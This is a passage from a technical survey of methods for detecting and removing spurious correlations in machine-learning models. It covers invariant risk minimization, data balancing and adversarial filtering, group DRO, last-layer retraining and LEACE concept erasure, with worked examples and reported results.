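"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on coloured MNIST digits. The model had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the experimenters had made a random 25% of the labels wrong, so no model could exceed 75% accuracy by using shape alone. The colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

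| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM worked nearly as well as removing the colour by hand, although nobody had told it that colour was the problem.

But a stable correlation can still be unintended. Comparing hospitals may well not stop a model from relying on chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung, since the two go together in every hospital. If recruiters in every city prefer European American names, comparing cities will not expose that prejudice. Conversely, the base rate of pneumonia on a ward is useful but varies from place to place, so IRM would discourage a model from using it. Comparing environments shows which correlations are unstable, but people still have to decide which correlations they want.

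### How many environments it takes

Even for unstable correlations, two environments may not be enough. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model of the data in which some features have a fixed relation to the answer, while the relation of dₑ other features changes between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure would be due to the method rather than a lack of examples. When the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution uses only the stable features if and only if there are more than dₑ environments.

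For example, suppose grass and fences both tend to appear with cows, and each has a strength that measures how well it separates cows from camels.

| | Grass | Fences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With data from countries A and B only, grass and fences each look unstable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both countries. If the noise is also the same in both, a classifier that uses this sum as well as the animal's shape passes IRM's test. The extra evidence gives it a lower loss than a classifier that uses shape alone, so IRM will select it. Adding data from country C rules out the sum, and no other weighted combination of the two features has the same non-zero strength in all three countries. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and a combination of dₑ features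 has dₑ weights that can be adjusted to satisfy those equations.

Images probably have far more unstable features than anyone has environments. Zech and colleagues, for example, had scans from only three hospital systems. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with too few environments, a classifier that uses *only* the unstable features can satisfy IRM's condition and make fewer errors in the training environments than the best classifier based on the stable ones.

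"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a worse case for data that mix stable and unstable features non-linearly, as images do. Its classifier uses only the stable features when an input resembles the training environments, and all the features otherwise. It behaves as intended on nearly all the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty from IRM, but in a sufficiently different environment it acts like an ordinarily trained model. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it gets nearly every answer wrong. The construction proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training would produce one. In the MNIST experiment, IRM did learn to disregard most of the colour with only two environments.

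### When nobody has recorded the environments

Many datasets come without any record of their environments, and several methods try to infer them from the inputs and answers alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example uses a shape and a colour, each of which points to one of two answers. In the pooled data, the two features are right or wrong with these probabilities:

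| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape right** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| **Shape wrong** | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Two different situations could produce this table. In the first, shape is the stable feature and is right 75% of the time in both environments, while colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour is stable at 85%, while shape is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Either way, shape is right 75% of the time on average and colour 85%, and both are right together 63.75% of the time (0.75 × 0.85). The pooled data are identical, so no algorithm can tell the situations apart, however many examples it has. If the data recorded which environment each example came from, anyone could see which feature's percentage changes. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture of environments, a different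 process with different stable features could have generated the same pooled data.

They then built both situations out of coloured digits and measured accuracy in a new environment where the unstable feature was usually wrong.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environments recorded | 66.4% | 84.7% |

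EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) first trains an ordinary model, then uses it to divide the data into environments, on the assumption that the model has learned mainly the spurious feature. The assumption holds when shape is stable, and EIIL then matches IRM without environment labels. When colour is stable, the assumption is false and EIIL discards colour, which it should have kept. A researcher who tried EIIL only on the usual version of the task, where shape is stable, might conclude that it had found the spurious feature from the data alone.

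Full environment labels are not always necessary. Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, a method that uses side information, such as the time or place of each observation, to search for the division of the data that makes unstable features look most unstable. They prove that ZIN works only if no division based on the side information changes how the stable features relate to the answer and, for each spurious feature, at least one division reveals a change in how that feature relates to the answer.

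Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on recognising smiles, with gender as the spurious feature. They withheld the gender labels and supplied other descriptions of the faces, such as "young" or "eyeglasses". Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one description and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. Location worked better than climate as side information for classifying land from satellite data. They say this is because climate itself helps to predict the type of land, which violates their first condition. Users of ZIN therefore need to know something about how the side information relates to the answer, though not which features are spurious.

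### How different the environments must be

A second hospital adds little information about which correlations are unintended if it has the same machines, patients and habits as the first. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how differences between environments affect the amount of data needed. They assume the data have d dimensions, of which k carry the stable relation to the answer and the other d − k are spurious. The task is to find the k stable directions, each of which may be a weighted combination of measurements.

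They measure the difference between environments with a quantity called γ. Take a fixed value x of the stable features, and let μₑⱼ(x) be the average value of spurious feature j in environment e among examples with that value. Then

γ² = average over x of [ maxⱼ ( maxₑ μₑⱼ(x) − minₑ μₑⱼ(x) )² ].

For each x, the formula takes the spurious feature whose average differs most between any two environments and squares that difference. If the environments only shift the spurious features by fixed amounts, γ is the largest shift in any one feature.

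The clearest results concern a model in which each spurious feature equals the answer times some strength, plus noise, and only the strengths vary between environments. If the strengths are the same everywhere, γ is 0 and every environment has the same distribution of data. Every choice of k directions then looks stable, so even unlimited data cannot identify the right one. Similarly, in the example of the red cubes and blue balls, giving the learner more boxes with the same contents would not help.

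If γ is above 0, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²).

The product k(d − k) is the number of independent quantities needed to specify k directions in a space of d dimensions. Every method has a substantial worst-case error with fewer than half the required examples. With more than twice the required number, at least one method has an error that shrinks steadily as the data grow. The constant of proportionality depends on factors such as noise, so the formula gives how the requirement changes but not its absolute size.

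Halving γ quadruples the data required. If 20 hospitals needed to supply 1,000 scans each, 20 hospitals that differed half as much would need to supply 4,000 each. According to the formula, finding hospitals that differ more therefore reduces the total number of scans needed. Doubling the number of hospitals without increasing how much they differ halves what each must supply but leaves the total unchanged.

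A large γ is not enough, because it may come from one spurious feature changing a lot while the others hardly vary. The formula therefore also assumes that every spurious direction varies by a comparable amount across the environments. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition for linear IRM. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can suffice when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

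In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them stable, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that a method identified from 20%, the average for picking four features at random, to 100%. The evidence from photographs is weaker. On two standard image collections, IRM did better in the conditions labelled "high diversity", but the spurious feature was also less closely tied to the answer in those conditions, and ordinary training improved more than IRM did.

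### When the answer exists but is slow to find

Even when the data are enough to identify the stable features, there may be no fast way to find them. An exhaustive search can try every set of features, but the number of sets grows very quickly. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, and more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 out of 200. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

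They also prove that the gap is unavoidable for some problems, assuming that a certain prediction task is hard. The answer in this task depends on a hidden combination of a few of the many measurements, and they assume that no fast algorithm can find that combination. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They then add one spurious feature whose relation to the answer differs between environments. An exhaustive search can find the stable direction from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that came reasonably close to it would also solve the original task, contradicting the assumption. The argument needs only two environments, and γ can be large.

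The assumption is plausible but unproven. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, in which an algorithm must find a small group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network. Computer scientists widely believe that this problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that its hardness implies their assumption. The result also concerns the worst case, so it shows that some problems of this kind are hard but does not establish whether those people meet in practice are.

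Their construction also has limited implications for removal, because the spurious feature it adds is easy to detect. The feature's correlation with the answer changes visibly from one environment to the other. A fast algorithm could discard it but would still have to solve the original prediction task, which is assumed to be hard. So the theorem is mainly about the difficulty of finding the right feature to use, which can be hard even when the wrong one is easy to spot.

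Zhou and colleagues list several conditions that make fast recovery possible. One is that spurious features change their correlation with the answer between environments and stable ones do not. They suggest computing each feature's correlation with the answer separately in every environment. A feature whose correlation varies widely may be spurious. If hardly any feature's correlation varies widely, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before trying a cleverer algorithm.

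### Supplying what the data lack

None of these theorems rules out using information from outside the dataset to find unintended correlations. Sometimes a single experiment is enough, as when placing one blue cube on the table would settle whether colour matters to stability. With a finished model, testers can change one feature of an input and see whether the output changes, as Lotfinia and colleagues did when they swapped one patient's X-ray for another's. This shows whether the model uses that feature, and the makers can then say whether they meant it to. But testers have to think of the feature first, and few people would think to test the combination of grass and fences.

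Developers can also describe what they want in more detail. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing a single training objective with a large collection of separate requirements, each with its own loss, source of examples and threshold for an acceptable result. A self-driving car, for instance, might have to imitate human drivers reasonably well on ordinary roads and also avoid collisions in rare hazardous situations. Once it meets the threshold for imitation, imitating better cannot make up for collisions. The developers train on some of the requirements and hold others back to test whether the model satisfies those too.

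Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many fresh requirements such a test needs. They score each violation by the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, and compare the average score on the training requirements with the average over all the requirements that might have been drawn. With their simplest method, estimating the difference between these averages to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 new requirements with ten examples each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully represent what people want is still an open problem. For example, if none of the requirements involves a cow away from grass, a model that recognises cows by the grass can pass them all.

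## Removing correlations by balancing the training data

Once a model's developers know which correlation they want to remove, they can add, edit or filter out training examples so that relying on that correlation no longer lowers the loss. Researchers call this balancing. The aim is to make p(y | x) = p(y), which means that the feature x no longer helps to predict the answer y.

### Adding counterexamples

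VQA is a large collection of photographs with questions and answers. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless the photograph showed one. When a question began "Do you see a", a program could answer "yes" without reading the rest or looking at the photograph, and be right 87% of the time.

To fix this, Goyal, Khot and colleagues built a second version, VQA 2.0, described in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). They showed workers a question, its photograph and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to pick one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong.

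A text-only model trained on the old data was 48.2% accurate on the old data but 41.4% accurate on the balanced data. The accuracy of the best model that also used the photographs fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Training that model on balanced data raised its accuracy on the balanced data to 56.1%, or 59.1% with twice as much training data.

The balance was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable photograph, such as one with a banana that wasn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old one. Drawings are easier to balance than photographs, because workers can edit the scene until the answer changes. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this with clipart, but a fifth of its balanced test set still had no counterpart.

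### Filtering out predictable examples

Adding counterexamples requires somebody to know which correlation to break. Adversarial filtering instead uses models to find the examples that are too easy. It began with *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene, whose makers replaced wrong answers that classifiers could easily spot. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version, AFLite, which deletes whole examples. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, as follows:

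1. Train a language model on a random 10% of the data, set that 10% aside, and use the model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the answers in the other. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores and return to step 2, until too few predictable examples remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

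Filtering doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted features, but it assumes that whatever a simple classifier can predict is a fault, which is only partly true. Filtering cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 92,000, and the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. With a random subset of the same size, accuracy was 88.3%. The accuracy of a version that saw only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed many real artifacts. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete examples that are genuinely easy.

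A better test is whether training on filtered data improves accuracy on other datasets. After training on the 182,000 examples left by milder filtering, RoBERTa scored 46.3% on one set of sentences designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. It scored 28.2% after training on the full data and 19.6% after training on a random 182,000 examples. The results for photographs were less encouraging. On a collection of difficult images, a classifier scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of the data and 8.5% after training on a random 40%, but 20.6% after training on everything. The filtered images were more useful for training than random ones, but not by enough to make up for the discarded data.

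Filtering can also undo balance that people built in by hand. The WinoGrande sentences came in pairs, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that AFLite often deleted only one sentence of a pair. Slightly more than half of the sentences it kept no longer had their partner.

### Why collected data keep acquiring correlations

Even a perfectly balanced dataset may not stay balanced as it grows. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of how people collect examples. Suppose that "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews if nobody had any preferences. A person collecting reviews sees a negative one with "amazing" in it, finds it odd, and rejects it with probability r. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so

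p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The probability is 0.5 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. If the person rejects one in five, r is 0.2 and the probability is 1/1.8, or 0.556. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what human preferences do to a dataset, not that people literally work this way.

To test whether such a deviation could be chance, they use the statistic

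z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p̂ is the observed share of positive reviews among n occurrences of the word. If p̂ is 0.556, z is about 1.1 at 100 occurrences, which chance could easily produce, and about 11 at 10,000, which it practically never would. Collecting more data in the same way therefore leaves the correlation as strong as before, and gives a model better evidence for it.

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on all 28,000 words in SNLI, with a baseline of 1/3 because there are three possible answers. They set the threshold at a z of roughly 5 to keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 1%. In the two-answer example, a word with r = 0.2 would exceed that threshold after about 2,000 occurrences. This helps explain why so many ordinary words failed the test, and why far fewer failed in a random quarter of the data.

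The amount of data also seems to affect how strongly models pick up these correlations. The effect of single words described earlier was 8 to 15 percentage points on SNLI but only 2.2 points on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the smaller amount of data.

Recruiting more annotators helps if their habits differ, because one person's preferences then offset another's, but it does not help with habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions or culture.

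Editing examples can help, but only if the edits change the answer about half the time. Consider a word that stays in the text while an editor changes something else. If the word originally goes with a positive answer with probability p, and an edit changes the answer with probability s, the probability in the edited examples is

(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p).

When s is 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever p was. When every edit changes the answer, 0.556 becomes 0.444, and the edited examples have the opposite correlation. Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version, which relies on independence assumptions that they say no human editor could meet. Their data fit the result fairly well. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and nearly all the detectable correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the answer,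 and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

Language models can now write the edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to one answer, then uses a language model to minimally alter examples so that each phrase also appears with a conflicting answer. This balances those phrases, but language models have their own habits of wording, so their edits may well introduce new correlations, as people's edits do.

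### Whether everything can be balanced

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is too little and balancing everything is too much. They start with a training set of four sentences:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

As in Eisenstein's toy language, no single word predicts the sentiment. A model could get all four right by learning what "not" does, but it could also memorise the four pairs. If it memorises them, it will label a sentence with "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To prevent that, the makers would have to balance pairs of words as well.

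The trouble is that the pairs also contain everything there is to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the XOR function, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (The four sentences have the same structure.) Neither input predicts the answer by itself. To balance the pairs, we have to add every input again with the opposite answer:

| Input | Original answer | Added answer |
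|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Now every input appears equally often with both answers, so no method can learn the function. The same happens with real text. If the longest document has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words includes balancing whole documents. Each document would have to appear equally often with every answer, so the data would contain nothing to learn.

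The argument is sound, but its last step involves removing correlations that a model's makers want it to learn, such as that "not good" is negative. Someone who wants to stop a model from treating "cat" as a sign of contradiction can balance "cat" and leave "not good" alone. So the argument shows that removing every association is a bad plan, but it doesn't rule out removing chosen ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data. They also make an exception for social biases, where they do not want a model to have a default assumption. They expect balancing to be only a partial remedy there too.

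The argument is a stronger objection to automatic filtering. A filter built on a stronger model can detect subtler patterns, and a strong enough one would also delete examples that a model can solve only by understanding them. There is no way to tell from the data when to stop filtering. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balance would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from.

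Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race, in which researchers filter a dataset until models do badly on it, and larger models then solve it within a year or two. The best accuracy rose from 47% to 93% on *HellaSwag* (2019), a harder successor to SWAG, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. They take this as a sign that larger models find correlations the filter missed, but scores would also rise if the models had become better at the task. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande when given only a few examples. Correlations specific to the WinoGrande training set can't easily explain that score, unless GPT-4's pretraining data included the set.

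### Balanced features can still affect the model

Khani and Liang (2020) prove in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a feature from a model's input can help or hurt, even when balancing has succeeded and the feature no longer predicts the answer.

They study linear models with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and training chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. In one of their examples there are four core features, the right answer is y = z₁ + z₃, and a spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training data are just two inputs, (1, 0, 0, 0) with y = 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0) with y = 0. Since s is 1 for both, it says nothing about y. The model nevertheless gives it some weight, because this reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 2/3:

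without s: prediction = z₁

with s: prediction = (2/3)z₁ − (1/3)z₂ + (1/3)s

The effect of removing s depends on the test inputs. The first two rows below show Khani and Liang's test, and the last two show a different test with the same values of s and y.

| Test input | s | y | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
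| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing s reduces the average squared error from 0.94 to 0.5 in the first test but increases it from 0.22 to 0.5 in the second. A developer who looked only at s and y could not tell the two cases apart. The example is artificial, and the difference would disappear with enough training data to determine every weight. But large models often have more parameters than examples, so developers should test how a model uses a feature even after balancing the training data.

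The evidence from hospitals is mixed. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from its two training hospitals when those two had equal rates of pneumonia, which suggests that balancing works. Compton and colleagues tried balancing on 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases. They discarded healthy scans from the hospital with the lower rate of disease until the rates matched, and again measured accuracy for whichever of the four patient groups had the lowest.

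Adding data from a second hospital without balancing lowered that accuracy in 47 cases. Balancing improved it in 45 of them, but training on both hospitals then beat training on one alone in only 33 of those 45. In the other 61 cases, where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered accuracy 26 times.

Lost data probably explain much of the harm from balancing. Pneumonia appears on 6.8% of the Boston scans but only 1.3% of the 113,000 from the NIH, so matching the rates means discarding about 91,000 healthy NIH scans, four fifths of the collection. When Compton and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, accuracy fell in 16% of cases instead of 27%.

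They also give a theoretical reason why balancing can fail. Equal rates make hospital and disease independent across the whole dataset, but the two may still be related among scans that look alike. Suppose a faint patch can come from either pneumonia or one hospital's scanner. Among scans with such a patch, those from the other hospital are more likely to show pneumonia, even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals.

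### Amplifying the correlations instead

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that partial balancing hides the remaining correlations, which makes it harder to tell whether a model can avoid relying on them. To test robustness, they propose instead training a model mostly on examples where the shortcut works, then testing it on examples where the shortcut fails.

One of their methods groups similar examples and counts an example as a counterexample if its answer is in the minority in its group. They removed all the counterexamples from the training half of a dataset of question pairs, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. RoBERTa's accuracy on the counterexamples in the test half fell from 73.5% to 31.3%, but only to 71.8% when they instead removed the same number of training examples at random. Removing the counterexamples lowered accuracy on the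 ordinary test only from 92.0% to about 88%, so the model still learned to handle typical cases.

Reif and Schwartz then put some of the counterexamples back. Across four datasets, restoring 20% of them recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even restoring 70% did not recover all of it. The first few counterexamples therefore help much more than later ones. When there were none, filtering the remaining data raised accuracy only from 31.3% to 32.5%, because filtering can make rare counterexamples more prominent but can't create them.

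Reif and Schwartz's method measures how well a model handles correlations, and developers would still need another way to improve this. Reif and Schwartz do not suggest collecting biased data on purpose.

### Balancing data for large language models

A large language model learns many of its correlations from pretraining text, and there is far too much of that text for people to edit or pair by hand. Much of the recent work therefore balances the smaller datasets that developers use for testing or fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data.)

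In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in tests of visual understanding. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, had it answer the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had answered every question. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2", which was also a common answer in the original VQA dataset nearly a decade earlier.

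They then used hand-written rules to delete 54% of the questions. A fine-tuned video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos, and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. Automatic deletion widened the gap only to 14.1–14.7 points, so the designers' knowledge of the test was useful. But their rules deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the shorter test no longer measures quite the same abilities.

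Deleting questions helped much less with MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. Training on its questions hardly helped the text-only model, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o had probably learned the knowledge it needed in pretraining, and balancing a test cannot remove that knowledge.

Deleting questions has one practical advantage over rewriting them. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which prunes tests of truthfulness for language models, notes that people must recheck the facts in every rewritten question, while the questions left after pruning have already been checked.

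Fine-tuning data can also help counter correlations learned in pretraining. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) report that small models fine-tuned with their method on 100 examples outperformed larger ones on two reasoning tests, including on questions unlike those in training. But the choice of data can also create new correlations. In an experiment in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted its political slant on unrelated topics.

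## Removing a known correlation during training or from a trained model

Developers who know which correlation they want to remove can also do so without changing the data, by changing either the training objective or the finished model. Invariant risk minimization, which compares environments, is one way to change training. A more direct way is to specify in the training procedure which groups of examples the model would get wrong by relying on the correlation.

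### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of examples on which a shortcut fails has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests it on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

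The developers have to label every training example with its group. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. If group g has n_g examples, the aim is to find parameters θ that

minimise max over g of [ (1/n_g) · Σ loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

where the sum runs over the examples in group g. The procedure gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
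2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Training increases the weight of groups with a high loss, so they have more influence on the parameters. The finished model receives only the picture, without a group label.

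| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling every group equally | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds, but not on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, similar to SNLI, in which negation correlates with contradiction. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with group DRO.

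Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to fit every training example, including those in the rarest group. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test. The researchers then added a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, which prevented a perfect fit. With this penalty, group DRO scored 86.7% on the worst group, while ordinary training scored 37.8% because it fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one.

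The method also depends on the group labels. Ye and colleagues call it a strong assumption that these labels are available, since few datasets record the background of every picture.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may not have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested these possibilities by training networks on the Waterbirds dataset in the ordinary way and then showing them birds on a plain grey background.

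| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of birds on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All birds on the matching background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained without misleading backgrounds. They did badly on the original pictures because they also used the background.

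This suggests repairing a trained network by retraining only its last layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible answer. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network normally, then discard its last layer and train a new one on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO. The method needs group labels only for the small set, and retraining takes minutes even for a large collection of images.

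The Waterbirds network had an advantage because its developers had already trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without such pretraining. In one experiment, each picture had an easy digit in its top half and a harder image in its bottom half, and both halves always indicated the same answer during training. The network then got every picture wrong in the worst group of mismatched pictures. With a new last layer, it could still classify pictures accurately from the bottom half when that half showed a digit or a piece of clothing. It did much less well with cars and trucks, so a sufficiently easy shortcut can keep a network from learning the core feature properly.

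Retraining only the last layer also did less than training the whole network to change a preference for texture over shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ImageNet network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

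The earlier layers do not change, so the representation still contains information about the background. Later training another last layer on unbalanced data may bring the shortcut back.

### Erasing a concept from the representation

Concept erasure changes a model's representation to prevent a classifier from predicting a chosen concept from it. Most methods are designed to stop only linear classifiers, which base their predictions on a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.

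Suppose a network represents each person by two numbers, a and b, where a is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and b is 1 for women and −1 for men. In a group of ten people, four of the five nurses are women and four of the five surgeons are men.

| | Number of people | Original (a, b) | After erasing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 4 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurse | 1 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
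| Female surgeon | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Male surgeon | 4 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Deleting b would not be enough, because a has an average of 0.6 for the women and −0.6 for the men. A linear classifier could use it to guess gender from profession. The women's average position is (0.6, 1) and the men's is (−0.6, −1), so the erasure has to collapse the direction that connects these two points. The projection

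(a, b) → (a − 0.6b, 0)

does this and gives the last column of the table. The average is now 0 for both women and men.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that a concept is linearly erased exactly when all its classes have the same average representation. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

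Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance that the points move. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the concept's averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the example, the formula gives the projection above, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 1.36. Projecting them at right angles to the line between the two averages would also erase gender but would move them by 1.53.

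Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of short biographies. Afterwards, a linear classifier could guess a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared how often the profession classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations.

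Developers can steer a generative model by changing its representations along a chosen direction while it runs. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE when the representations have already been standardised, so the guarantee for this kind of steering has the same gaps as LEACE's.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

In the table, the women end up at −1.6 and 0.4, and the men at −0.4 and 1.6. A nonlinear classifier can identify everyone's gender correctly by using several cut-offs. A single cut-off at 0 gets eight out of ten right, which amounts to guessing gender from profession. Training a linear classifier with the usual loss will not produce that cut-off, because the one woman at −1.6 offsets the four at 0.4. LEACE's guarantee covers only what such training can achieve, so the information can still be there.

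Belrose and colleagues suspect that preventing all nonlinear classifiers from detecting a concept without damaging the representation is infeasible, unless somebody knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

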